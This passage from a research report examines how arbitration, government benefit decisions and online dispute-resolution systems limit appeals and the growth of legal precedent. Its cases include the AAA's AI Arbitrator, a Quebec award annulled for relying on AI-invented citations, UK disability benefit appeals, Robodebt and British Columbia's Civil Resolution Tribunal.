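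A direct test would count appellate opinions in one field before and after arbitration became common there, but no one appears to have done this. Disputes between investors and stockbrokers would suit the test because most of them left the courts soon after 1987, when the Supreme Court began enforcing brokers' arbitration clauses against claims under the main federal securities statute. Researchers would have to account for changes in the statutes and in the number of disputes, and read the opinions to separate new rulings from applications of old ones.

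Courts have developed plenty of law about arbitration itself. *Concepcion*, *Hall Street* and *Jules* all decided who must arbitrate or what courts may do with an award, rather than the parties' original claims.

### The return of sexual harassment claims

In March 2022, the United States partly reversed the trend with the Ending Forced Arbitration of Sexual Assault and Sexual Harassment Act, which lets a person who alleges either kind of conduct go to court despite an arbitration clause or a ban on class actions. The Act applies to disputes and claims that arose on or after the day it became law.

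This could serve as a natural experiment, because similar claims, such as those over race or age discrimination, mostly stayed subject to arbitration. If arbitration had been keeping legal questions out of the courts, appellate opinions on harassment should increase after 2022 compared with opinions on other kinds of discrimination.

No one appears to have published that comparison yet, and it would be hard to interpret. The Act followed both the #MeToo movement and the pandemic, which changed how many people complained and where they worked. Some courts have held that a valid harassment claim keeps the whole lawsuit out of arbitration, including the employee's other claims, so the Act also affects part of the comparison group. Appeals also take years, and some of the early ones concern the Act itself. In *Olivieri v. Stifel* (2024), for example, a federal appeals court considered when a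 claim arises if the harassment continued after the Act took effect.

### Arbitrators' use of precedent, and mass arbitration

Arbitrators do consider the law. In *Judging-Lite* (2012), the law professor Mark Weidemaier examined published awards and found that arbitrators often write reasoned decisions with many citations. In some fields, they have built something like their own case law. For example, arbitrators in disputes between unions and employers have cited one another's published awards for decades.

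Weidemaier found that in fields where courts have set precedents, arbitrators mainly cite those precedents. This benefits the parties, who get a decision based on recognised law, but it means that arbitrators depend on the courts for new rules. If courts stop issuing decisions in a field, careful arbitrators will keep applying the old ones.

Some disputes still get to court because customers opt out of arbitration. Many clauses let a new customer do this within about a month of signing. Few seem to do so, although in principle a single customer who opted out could bring a test case.

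Mass arbitration has had more visible effects. Companies often promise to pay the arbitration fees, so lawyers began filing thousands of individual claims at once. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the delivery company DoorDash to arbitrate with more than 5,000 couriers, at a cost of millions of dollars in fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after facing about 75,000 demands from customers. Valve dropped its clause in 2024, while LaPaglia's case was pending. Mass claims usually end in settlements, which set no precedent, but when a company drops its clause, later customers can sue it in court. Many companies that kept their clauses have rewritten them to make mass filings harder.

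### Appeals on a point of law in England

English law lets courts set precedent in some arbitrated disputes. Under section 69 of the Arbitration Act 1996, a party may ask a court to decide a question of law arising from an award, unless the parties have excluded this right. The appeal needs either the other side's consent or the court's permission. The court gives permission only if the answer will substantially affect a party's rights, the arbitrators were asked to decide the question, and it is fair for a court to step in despite the parties' choice of arbitration. The arbitrators' decision must also be obviously wrong or, on a question of general public importance, at least open to serious doubt.

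The Commercial Court in London received 56 applications to appeal arbitration awards in 2017, and a few dozen is typical for a year. Judges refuse most of them, but the cases they let through have shaped contract law well beyond arbitration. In *RTI v MUR Shipping* (2024), a shipowner refused payment in euros because its contract specified dollars. The UK Supreme Court used the case to settle how far a party must go to overcome an obstacle that would otherwise excuse it from performing, a question that arises under many commercial contracts.

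The permission test helps explain why so few appeals can matter so much, since it favours doubtful questions that affect other people. But parties can still prevent an appeal by choosing arbitration rules that exclude it. The rules of the London Court of International Arbitration and the International Chamber of Commerce exclude section 69 appeals, so most cases come from trades such as shipping and commodities that use other rules. In 2016 Lord Thomas, then Lord Chief Justice, warned that the limits on appeals were holding back commercial law and called for wider access.

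Parliament did not follow him. The Law Commission, the official body that advises on law reform, reviewed section 69 and recommended no change, and the Arbitration Act 2025 kept the right of appeal and its permission test. English consumers depend less on such appeals, because the law treats an arbitration clause as unfair when a consumer's claim is for £5,000 or less.

### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its AI Arbitrator in the autumn of 2025. Despite the name, a human arbitrator issues every award. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a process that works roughly as follows:

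| Stage | Software | Parties | Human arbitrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities | Check and correct the summaries | Not yet involved |
| Case summary | Sets out the positions, timeline and main issues | Comment on it | Reviews the summary and the comments |
| Analysis | Analyses each main issue | Do not see it | Edits the issues and gives the software feedback |
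| Award | Drafts a proposed award | See only the final version | Revises, completes and issues it |

Both parties must agree to use the system, and an existing contract that names the AAA's rules does not count as agreement, according to National Law Review. The system takes two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, with claims of up to $25,000. The parties can choose an advisory result instead of a binding one, and the claimant pays $2,500, according to an article on Mondaq. According to the same article, the AAA has given no firm guidance on how closely the human arbitrator must review the draft. The lack of guidance could matter more if this review becomes routine.

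The AAA reports that cases using its AI arbitrator finish 20–25% faster and cost at least 35% less than ordinary documents-only arbitration. It also told Bloomberg Government, for *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), that the time could fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, a cut of 40–50%. Neither figure comes from a large number of finished cases. As of March 2026, the system had not produced its first award, partly because both sides must agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

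The AAA has also announced the Resolution Simulator, the forecasting tool described earlier, and plans to extend the AI Arbitrator to other types of dispute. In May 2026, National Law Review expected the next type to be disputes between insurers and healthcare providers, which are numerous and often small. Dechert expected new types to be added before the end of the year. The AAA's product page still lists only construction cases, and the association has not published the number of awards.

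If the AAA's AI arbitrator spreads, it could strengthen arbitration's effect on precedent. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er warns that it may suppress novel legal arguments missing from the past awards the AAA trained it on. The human arbitrator can still accept such an argument, but would have to notice that the AI's draft had undervalued it. The concern is reasonable but so far untested.

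The arrangement is almost the reverse of a human-only appellate tier. A person checks every draft before it binds anyone, but if that person misses a legal error, a court will normally let the award stand.

### Challenges to awards that may rest on AI

LaPaglia also complained that his arbitrator, who was not using the AAA's system, had let AI make the decision. His lawyers argued that a contract promising "a neutral arbitrator" did not allow this. According to the extract from the petition on The Volokh Conspiracy, part of their evidence was that a law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether a paragraph of the award looked AI-written, and ChatGPT's response was that the style suggested it was. This is weak evidence because chatbots cannot reliably recognise AI writing. The court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction, so it never assessed the evidence.

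A Canadian court has ruled on an arbitrator's use of AI. In *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, a housing provider claimed C$1,225,000 from a public health body, and the arbitrator rejected the claim because the notice of dispute came after a 90-day deadline. The award cited an untraceable article and four court decisions that did not exist. A fifth decision was real but irrelevant, according to Mondaq's *When AI Hallucinates The Law*. The Quebec Superior Court annulled the award in April 2026, finding that the arbitrator had delegated his authority to AI. Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported annulment of its kind.

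The arbitrator may dispute the finding. A comment posted under his name below Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) says that he wrote the whole award himself and completed his reasoning before the references were added.

The housing provider had also argued that the arbitrator got the law wrong. Gowling WLG's *Quebec court weighs in on AI use in arbitration* reports that the court rejected this argument because an arbitrator's legal error is no basis for annulment. The court also found that the 90-day deadline was valid anyway. The provider won a new arbitration because of how the arbitrator had reached his decision, and it could well lose again on the same deadline. Challenges of this kind may produce precedents about AI in arbitration without developing the law that arbitrators apply.

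American courts might be less willing to intervene. David Horton, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough to overturn an award, because courts generally cannot examine an arbitrator's reasoning.

From January 2027, arbitrators under California's arbitration act may not delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI, according to Mayer Brown's *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026). They must also tell the parties before relying on AI-generated information from outside the record. Reed Smith's *California Senate Bill 574 proposes AI regulations for attorneys, arbitrators* (2026) concluded that an earlier version of the bill would have kept the AI Arbitrator out of arbitrations based in California. Whether the final law does so may depend on whether drafting an award for a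 human to revise counts as part of the decision. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, so the courts may well have to decide this question of arbitration law.

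## Why do so few people challenge mass government decisions?

In Britain, people appeal against only about 7% of first decisions on the main disability benefit. Someone who is refused the benefit can take the decision to an independent tribunal for free, and has signed no appeal waiver or arbitration clause that would prevent this. Claimants win about two-thirds of the hearings.

Such decisions are probably the closest existing parallel to automated rulings, because officials make them in huge numbers and they stand unless somebody objects.

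### Three kinds of burden

In *Administrative Burden* (2018), the American public policy scholars Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan explain that dealing with the state imposes three kinds of cost. Learning costs are the effort of finding out that a right exists, whether one qualifies for it and how to claim it. Compliance costs include filling in forms, gathering documents, attending appointments and paying fees. Psychological costs include stress, stigma and the loss of control over one's affairs. They argue that governments sometimes create these burdens deliberately, to limit a programme without openly cutting it.

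All three raise the cost of appealing. Learning costs can also distort a claimant's estimate of the benefit, since someone who doesn't know how often tribunals overturn refusals may think an appeal is hopeless.

In *'It's my lifeline'*, Taylor describes the burdens of claiming Personal Independence Payment (PIP), which helps with the extra costs of disability. Claimants look for someone to help with 40 pages of forms, take time off work for an assessment and then worry for weeks about the result. Taylor writes for Scope, a charity that campaigns for disabled people, but a government review led by the minister Sir Stephen Timms reached a similar view in November 2026. It found the process "complex, hard to navigate, burdensome" and sometimes "dehumanising", according to LBC's *Process for claiming disability benefit is too 'complex' and 'dehumanising'*. Challenging a refusal adds to these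 burdens.

### One refusal, stage by stage

Suppose a woman with epilepsy scores seven points in her PIP assessment and needs eight. Suppose also that no court has decided whether the phone app that reminds her to take her tablets counts as an "aid". If it does, she gets the eighth point. PIP pays £30.30 to £194.60 a week, so even the smallest award is worth nearly £1,600 a year.

The refusal letter gives her a month to ask the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to look at the decision again. She cannot appeal without this step, which is called mandatory reconsideration. If DWP still refuses, she has another month to complete a different form and appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of the department.

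Both stages are slow. Half of the reconsiderations on new claims that DWP finished in April 2026 had taken more than 43 days, and 71,000 PIP reconsiderations were waiting in October, according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). Benefit appeals that ended between April and June had taken an average of 37 weeks, according to *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026).

DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) tracks what happened after 3.6 million first decisions in England and Wales between 2021 and 2025. The table gives the results per 1,000 decisions. The number of hearings is an estimate based on the other figures.

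| Stage | Remaining | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First decision after an assessment | 1,000 | |
| Claimant asks for reconsideration | 200 | 80% |
| Claimant appeals | 70 | 65% |
| Tribunal decides the case at a hearing | About 45 | About 35% |
| Tribunal overturns the decision | About 30 | About 35% |

Many of the 800 who leave at the first stage had no reason to challenge the decision, because DWP awarded PIP in 54% of these decisions. But even if every request for reconsideration came from someone DWP had refused, 57% of those refused would not have requested reconsideration, and about 85% would not have appealed. The true shares must be higher, because some people who receive an award ask for a larger one.

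Satisfaction with the result is a less likely explanation for the second loss. Only 16% of completed reconsiderations changed the award, and 34% led to an appeal. So at least 60% of the people whom reconsideration did not help did not appeal, although they had cared enough to object once. Some probably accepted that DWP was right. Others may have given up after the same department gave them the same answer twice.

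Some appeals end before a hearing because DWP changes its decision in the claimant's favour. This happened in 19% of appeals over first decisions and 45% of those over later reviews of an award. The statistics don't give DWP's reasons, which could be new medical evidence or a wish to avoid a ruling. In either case, the woman with the app would get her money, but later claimants would learn nothing from her case.

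A win at the First-tier Tribunal would not help the next claimant much either, because the tribunal's decisions bind only the parties. A precedent requires an appeal to the Upper Tribunal, and the losing side needs permission to argue there that the first tribunal made an error of law. A further appeal to the Court of Appeal also needs permission.

The Upper Tribunal publishes its important rulings, and they can have little to do with the benefit itself. In *YC v The Secretary of State for Work and Pensions (PIP)* (2026), for example, a First-tier Tribunal had done its own research, got a wrong result and used it to judge whether the claimant was believable. The Upper Tribunal judge held that the First-tier Tribunal should have let the claimant comment on the research first.

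PIP appeals rose by 52% between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, but not necessarily because people became more willing to appeal. In the quarter to April 2026, DWP finished 42% more reconsiderations than a year earlier, which gave more people the chance to appeal. It also granted 37% of new claims, down from 43%.

### Medicare Advantage

American health coverage shows a similar pattern. Medicare is the public insurance programme for older people and some disabled people. In the part called Medicare Advantage, private insurers provide the coverage, and doctors must get the insurer's approval, known as prior authorisation, before giving certain treatments.

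*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, from the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and 80.7% of the appeals at least partly succeeded. They therefore filed about 470,000 appeals, of which about 380,000 at least partly succeeded, and left 3.6 million denials unchallenged. The American Hospital Association's notice *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024* (2026) describes the success rate as similar to that of earlier years.

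Appeal rates also differ widely between insurers. *Medicare Advantage + prior authorizations*, from Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 50.4% of denials by the insurer Cigna led to an appeal in 2022, compared with an average of 10%. Differences in the insurers' procedures, in the treatments they refuse, or in how they count appeals could all contribute to this gap, which patients' determination alone seems unlikely to explain.

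Appealed denials, like appealed court rulings, are not a random sample, so their success rate of about 80% doesn't show that the same share of unchallenged denials, nearly 3 million in 2024, were also wrong. A successful appeal also doesn't always mean that the insurer made a mistake, because the doctor may have sent a document that the first request lacked.

The better method is to re-examine a random sample of all denials, appealed or not. The inspector general of the US health department did this in a 2022 report, using 250 prior authorisation denials that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. Doctors and other experts concluded that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. If the same rate held in 2024, about 530,000 of the 4.1 million denials would have been wrong. That is far fewer than one would estimate from the success rate on appeal, but more than the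 number that insurers overturned.

PIP seems to have no comparable audit. Reconsiderations, DWP's concessions and hearings together changed about 75 of every 1,000 first decisions, but that rate is weak evidence about the other 925. Tribunals overturn so many decisions partly because they question claimants in person, so a tribunal might decide some of those 925 differently even if DWP's official made a reasonable decision on the papers.

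### What happened when Britain charged a fee

PIP appeals are free, so they provide no evidence of how much fees matter. The clearest British evidence comes from employment tribunals, where workers bring claims over issues such as unpaid wages, unfair dismissal and discrimination. Most of these claims are against private employers, but the government set the fees. It charged nothing until July 2013, when it introduced fees totalling £390 for a simple claim that went to a hearing and £1,200 for a more complex one. Appeals carried further fees, and people on low incomes could apply for a reduction.

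Claims fell by up to 70%, according to New Law Journal's *Tribunal fees get the push* (2017). Compulsory conciliation began in 2014 and may explain part of the lower level, but the sharp fall started earlier. After tribunal fees ended in July 2017, claims by individual workers more than doubled within a year. The fall and the recovery together are strong evidence that the fees were the main cause.

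The government had argued that fees would discourage weak claims. If so, a higher share of the remaining claims should have succeeded, but Salter and Bryden (2017) point out that the statistics do not show this increase. Success rates are an imperfect test, because employers may also have changed which claims they settled. Still, the statistics do not support the idea that a flat fee mainly deters people with weak claims.

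UNISON, a trade union, challenged the fees and lost twice before winning at the UK Supreme Court in *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). The seven justices unanimously held that the fees were unlawful because they prevented access to justice. Lord Reed, who gave the lead judgment, wrote that the fall in claims was "so sharp, so substantial, and so sustained" that many people must have found the fees unaffordable.

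He added that a fee can block a claim even when the worker can afford it. Someone owed £500 in wages would have to risk £390 to recover it. No sensible person would do that unless they were almost certain to win, get the fee back and be paid by the employer.

Lord Reed then argued that when people do not bring claims, others can lose too. The government had treated tribunals mainly as a service to their users, who should therefore help to pay for them. In reply, he cited *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), in which a woman sued over a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. Her case established that manufacturers owe a duty of care to their customers, which benefited many people besides her and her lawyers.

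He also gave the more ordinary reason that employers obey the law, and settle fairly when they break it, partly because they know workers can sue. If claims become too expensive, the rights Parliament created can lose their effect even where the law is clear. Ford argues in *Employment Tribunal Fees and the Rule of Law* that the judgment has very significant implications for any system that leaves individual claimants to enforce employment or social rights.

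The court did not estimate how many precedents the fees had prevented. Most of the claims the fees deterred probably concerned facts, such as whether an employer had paid for certain hours. But the fees also applied to the few claims that raised new legal questions, so both kinds would have become rarer.

### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used software to claim back supposed overpayments from people who had received welfare benefits. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023).

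The main error was income averaging. Australian benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually showed a total for the year. The software divided the total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, lost her job and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights. She correctly reported no earnings and received A$500 each time. The software would attribute A$1,000 of earnings to each of those fortnights. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, it would calculate her entitlement as only A$50 a fortnight and bill her for A$5,850 that she did not owe.

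She could correct the figure by supplying payslips, but the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, and few people keep payslips that long. The recipient had to disprove the debt, when normally the government would have to prove it, so all the burdens that Herd and Moynihan describe fell on her. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that disadvantage, disability or distress left some recipients unable to answer the letters. The government also passed some debts to private collectors.

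The share of people who challenged their debts is uncertain, but a rough upper limit on the share who reached a tribunal is about one in seven. An official told the later inquiry that the Administrative Appeals Tribunal made 13,000 decisions a year, The New Daily reported. That is 52,000 decisions over four years, compared with 381,000 people who had debts, and not all of those decisions were about averaging.

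The challenges that did reach the tribunal often succeeded. Bill Shorten, the minister who dealt with the aftermath, told parliament that the tribunal had questioned the legal basis of averaging from 2016 onwards, according to the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*. Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled against the method several times in 2017. Each ruling cancelled or reopened only one person's debt, and the software kept producing others.

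The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, examined why these rulings changed so little. The tribunal's first tier did not normally publish its decisions, but an appeal to the second tier would have made the cases public. Recipients who had won had no reason to appeal, and the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, chose not to. The Commission found, in a passage quoted in The Canberra Times, that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and continued averaging.

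The department avoided a precedent by accepting each defeat, as an insurer can by paying the customers who object. Some of this may not have been deliberate. The manager of the department's appeals branch told the inquiry that her 400 staff could not possibly read every tribunal decision. She also admitted that she had not read a key ruling or the 2014 legal advice that averaging would be unlawful. Either way, the department kept using a method it had repeatedly failed to defend.

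A court ruling did not come until November 2019. Legal aid lawyers in Victoria had brought a case for Madeleine Masterton earlier that year, but the government dropped her debt, which left the judge little to decide. They then brought a second case for Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. The government dropped her debt too, but the case continued because she also claimed interest on the seized money. The government then conceded, and the Federal Court declared, with both sides' consent, that her debt had no valid basis.

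The declaration came without the contested judgment that a full hearing would have produced, but it was public and came from a court. The government had already announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone, and in 2020 it agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement with the people affected. One determined litigant with free lawyers brought about these changes after a series of private tribunal rulings had failed to do so.

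Holmes called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Her recommendations included measures to stop officials from ignoring relevant tribunal decisions. She also recommended a new legal framework for automation in government services, which, according to The Standard, was to include a clear path for review. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle, and acknowledged that institutional checks should have stopped the scheme long before the court did.

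Robodebt used a simple formula, not AI, and anyone could have tested it against a payslip. The case suggests that a human-only appellate tier could control the law only if a successful appeal changed the software's rule for everyone, because correcting one result leaves the same error in all the others. This is an inference from one scheme, but it is hard to see how such a tier could control the law otherwise.

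### What gets more people to object?

Ending the employment tribunal fees is the clearest example of a reform that increased challenges, but few studies have tested how simpler notices or better help affect appeals against government decisions. One exception is a study of property tax in Dallas County, Texas, where homeowners can protest their home's official valuation. *My Taxes Are Too Darn High* (2020), by Brad Nathan and two colleagues, used a field experiment and a natural experiment, and found that the potential savings and the trouble of protesting both strongly affected whether homeowners protested.

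Trials on related decisions give a better idea of how large these effects are. Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied about 30,000 older people in Pennsylvania who probably qualified for food assistance but did not receive it. Within nine months, 6% of those who were not contacted had enrolled, compared with 11% of those who received information and 18% of those who also received help with the application. Those who responded tended to qualify for smaller benefits than the average recipient. If appeals work the same way, making it easier to appeal would lead more people with modest claims to do so, and some of them might raise questions that rarely reach a tribunal today.

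Simpler documents and reminders also make people more likely to turn up to court. In New York City, a redesigned summons reduced missed court dates by 13%, and text messages reduced them by 21%, according to a 2020 study by Alissa Fishbane, Aurelie Ouss and Anuj Shah. But a missed court date could lead to an arrest warrant, so people with a summons had a stronger reason to act than someone deciding whether to appeal.

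The evidence on lawyers is mixed. James Greiner and Cassandra Pattanayak randomly offered free help from Harvard law students to people with unemployment benefit appeals in Massachusetts. Claimants who received an offer won 76% of the time and those who didn't won 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. Many claimants who didn't receive an offer found representation elsewhere. Everyone in the trial already had an appeal under way, so it didn't test whether free help would lead more people to appeal.

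Britain has also tried making the first challenge more effective. In 2019, DWP began phoning claimants during reconsideration to ask for more evidence. The share of reconsiderations that changed the award rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. Other things may have changed that year, and the share has since fallen to 26%, but the rise suggests that some refusals had stood only because nobody had asked claimants for more evidence. Better reconsideration helps claimants quickly, but it also removes strong cases before a tribunal can rule on them.

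A more radical option is to forward cases automatically. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds any part of its denial on appeal, federal rules require it to send the case to an independent reviewer, even if the patient does nothing more. If PIP reconsiderations worked this way, about 165 of every 1,000 first decisions would go to the tribunal, compared with 70 now. The tribunal would struggle to hear them, since it already had 129,000 open benefit cases in June 2026. Most of the forwarded cases would probably be about how far someone can walk or whether they can cook, and only a few would raise a question as new as the one about the phone app.

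The Timms review recommends a single online application system and help from an independent person, such as a charity worker, according to the Campaign for Disability Justice's *The Timms Review* (2026). The government has not yet decided whether to adopt these proposals, which would mainly help people make a claim. Anyone whose claim DWP refused would still have to ask for reconsideration and then appeal.

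## How many disputes move from online platforms to courts?

Online dispute resolution (ODR), the handling of a dispute wholly or mainly through an internet platform, makes it easier to start a claim, but not necessarily to continue one in court. Figures from British Columbia's online tribunal and China's internet courts suggest that only about 2% of decisions go further. For most other platforms, nobody seems to publish a rate.

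### Three kinds of online system

Suppose a buyer pays C$1,000 online for a camera that never works, and the marketplace's complaints system refuses her a refund. That system offers no appeal to a court, but she can usually sue the seller unless she has agreed to arbitration. If she goes to a public online tribunal instead, a statute sets out how the loser can challenge the decision. If a court hears her case online, the ordinary rules on appeals apply.

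| | Private marketplace | Public online tribunal (British Columbia) | Online court (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can go to a court | Buyer or seller | Either party | Either party |
| Deadline | The usual time limit for lawsuits, often years | 60 days from the decision | 15 days from receiving the judgment |
| Cost | An ordinary court fee | C$200 to file, plus smaller fees and perhaps the other side's costs | A fee that usually depends on the amount in dispute |
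| What the court does | Hears the dispute from the beginning | Reviews the tribunal's decision | Reconsiders the facts and law that the appeal disputes |

### A claim in British Columbia

The Civil Resolution Tribunal opened in 2016 as Canada's first online tribunal. Its cases include small claims of up to C$5,000, condominium (strata) disputes and some vehicle accident claims. Human tribunal members make the decisions.

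The buyer would start with the Solution Explorer, a free online tool that asks simple questions and provides legal information and template letters. To file a claim, she would pay C$125, according to HiiL's *One-Stop Shop Dispute Resolution* (2022), a case study from a Dutch justice institute. She and the seller could then negotiate on a confidential platform, and if that failed, a case manager would try to help them agree. If they still disagreed, a tribunal member would decide the claim for another C$100, usually from written evidence alone. Courts can enforce the decision like a court order.

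The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* shows how few disputes go all the way:

| Year to March 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Uses of the Solution Explorer | 35,146 |
| New claims | 8,806 |
| Disputes closed | 6,928 |
| Closed by agreement or withdrawal | 3,740 |
| Closed because a party did not respond or comply | 1,097 |
| Closed by a final decision | 1,598 |
| Applications to a court for review | 33 |

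The tribunal suggests that many people who used the Solution Explorer without filing a claim resolved their disputes on their own. Others probably gave up, but the tool is anonymous, so nobody can check.

The 33 applications amount to about one for every 48 final decisions, although some may concern decisions from the year before.

### Objection, appeal and judicial review

Until the middle of 2022, small claims decisions were much easier to challenge. A party who disliked the decision could cancel it by filing a notice of objection within 28 days (Civil Resolution Tribunal, 2022). Either side could then take the dispute to the Provincial Court for a new trial "as if the CRT process had not occurred", according to *CRT 101*, a guide by the law firm AHBL.

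In the year to March 2020, parties objected to 132 small claims decisions, or 15% of the total, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2019/2020*. The legislature abolished objections from July 2022, leaving judicial review by the province's Supreme Court as the only way to challenge a decision, according to the tribunal's *CRT Annual Report 2022/2023*. In the year to March 2025, there were 18 applications for review of small claims decisions, compared with 1,081 final decisions, a rate of 1.7%.

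Judicial review offers losing parties less and costs them more, which is a more likely explanation than their becoming nine times more satisfied in five years. The BC Supreme Court's *Judicial Review Package* lists a C$200 fee for the petition that starts a case, C$80 for a notice of application and C$40 for swearing an affidavit. A party who loses the review may also have to pay the other side's costs, and one who wins may only get a new decision from the same tribunal, which could reach the same result, as the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *What is a judicial review?* warns. If the buyer has a 40% chance of overturning the decision and then a 50% chance of winning the new one, a review of her C$1,000 claim is worth C$200 to her on average, which the petition fee alone would use up.

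The 15% figure may overstate how many people wanted a judge to hear their case. A debtor could object simply to delay payment, and the tribunal did not report how many objectors went on to the Provincial Court.

The change may have helped the law develop. Far fewer losers now challenge their decisions, but slightly more of them reach a court that can set binding precedent. Nine small claims went to judicial review between 2017 and March 2022, compared with 18 in the latest year alone. A Provincial Court judge's ruling on a small claim sets no binding precedent, whereas the tribunal must follow the Supreme Court.

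Strata disputes filed before 2019 had a different kind of appeal, in which a party could ask the Supreme Court for permission to appeal on a question of law. One factor in the statutory test, reproduced in *New Procedure for Appealing CRT Decisions* (Fitzpatrick, 2021), was whether the issue was important enough that the court should resolve it "to establish a precedent". The test was meant to find novel disputes, but the legislature replaced this kind of appeal with judicial review.

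Parties started 78 strata appeals and reviews up to March 2022, equal to 5% of the 1,563 strata decisions in that period. In the next three years they started 19, equal to 2.4% of 807 decisions. The end of appeals could explain part of the fall, but the tribunal probably also raised more open questions in its early years.

The courts also look less closely at some of the tribunal's legal rulings. Under the Civil Resolution Tribunal Act (BC Publications), where the law treats the tribunal as an expert, a judge must accept its reading of the law unless that reading is "patently unreasonable". The Supreme Court has applied this standard to strata disputes, and Clicklaw Wikibooks' *Small Claims Appeals* says the defect must almost border on the absurd. A judge who upholds a decision on this basis has not ruled that the tribunal was right, so the legal question can stay open. *The Civil Resolution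 Tribunal*, from the Canadian Bar Association's BC branch, objects that the tribunal will generally have the final say on strata claims worth millions of dollars.

### What the courts did with the cases

The tribunal publishes summaries of selected court rulings but no full count of results. Its reports for 2022/23 and 2024/25 cover nine disputes over its decisions, and the courts changed the result in four. This sample is too small and selective to give a reversal rate.

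In one of the nine, a strata corporation, which manages a building for its owners, wanted an inflatable hot tub removed from a balcony where the bylaws allowed only certain items, including "patio furniture". The tribunal held that the tub was furniture, following earlier decisions based on whether an object was easy to move. The Supreme Court agreed, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2024, holding that moveability was a distraction and that judges should read bylaws according to their ordinary meaning and purpose. Because the corporation persisted, the court corrected an approach that the tribunal had used before and could have kept using.

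But a judge can hear a dispute and still leave a question undecided. In the BC Supreme Court's *Sidhu v. British Columbia (Civil Resolution Tribunal)* (2025), the province's public car insurer had argued before the tribunal that the claim was too late. It then filed no response in court and did not attend the hearing, and the judge reported not knowing why. A question about the tribunal's statute first came up during oral argument, and the judge left it for the tribunal to consider first.

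### Domain names

Trademark owners can use the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy (UDRP) to recover web addresses that other people registered in bad faith. Anyone who registers a .com address accepts this policy by contract. The trademark owner must prove that the address is identical or confusingly similar to its trademark, that the holder has no legitimate interest in the address, and that the holder registered and is using it in bad faith. A panel of one or three private experts decides from written submissions. The panel can transfer or cancel the address but cannot award damages.

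*Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Procedure* (2008) explains that a panel's decision, unlike an arbitration award, is not final, and either side can go to court. A domain name holder who loses has ten business days to sue before the registrar carries out the decision. If the holder sues in time, in a court whose jurisdiction the trademark owner has accepted, the registrar puts the transfer on hold.

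American courts decide domain-name disputes afresh after a UDRP decision. *How to challenge a UDRP Decision* (NIPC News, 2015) lists several courts in England that could hear a challenge. In the same year, however, the High Court held in *Yoyo.email v Royal Bank of Scotland* that the policy itself gives a losing domain holder no claim, so a holder there needs another legal ground to sue.

The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the largest provider of panels, handled a record 6,282 domain disputes in 2025, according to Domain Name Wire's *WIPO handles record number of domain disputes in 2025* (2026). Trademark owners lost 5% of these disputes, 15% settled, and the rest ended in a transfer or cancellation. WIPO and its main rival together produced 8,236 decisions, but nobody appears to know how many led to a lawsuit, because WIPO's website lists only a selection of related court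 cases.

Even a lawsuit may not produce a contested ruling. The American company Marchex lost two domain names to a Brazilian firm before a panel in 2014 and sued in Virginia. The Brazilian firm did not defend the case, and Marchex asked for a default judgment and $100,000 in damages, according to CircleID's *Challenging UDRP Awards in Courts of Competent Jurisdiction* (2016). CircleID describes it as an open question whether a court can award such damages without personal jurisdiction over a foreign defendant.

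Panels have developed their own rules with little help from courts. In 2000, the Australian phone company Telstra complained about an address that the holder had registered but never used for a website. The policy requires "use" in bad faith, and it was unclear whether doing nothing could count. The panel held that it could in some circumstances, and panels have followed that decision for more than twenty years. No panel has to follow another, but WIPO publishes the decisions and a guide to the views most panels share.

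This is an exception to Landes and Posner's prediction that private judges will produce too few rules. Rules develop more easily because panels publish their reasons, a short policy applies worldwide, and a fairly small group of lawyers and panellists handles many of the cases. But the trademark owner chooses the provider, and many domain-name holders never respond, so panels often hear only one side. Panels have also disagreed over websites that criticise a trademark's owner, and no higher body can settle such disagreements.

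### China's internet courts

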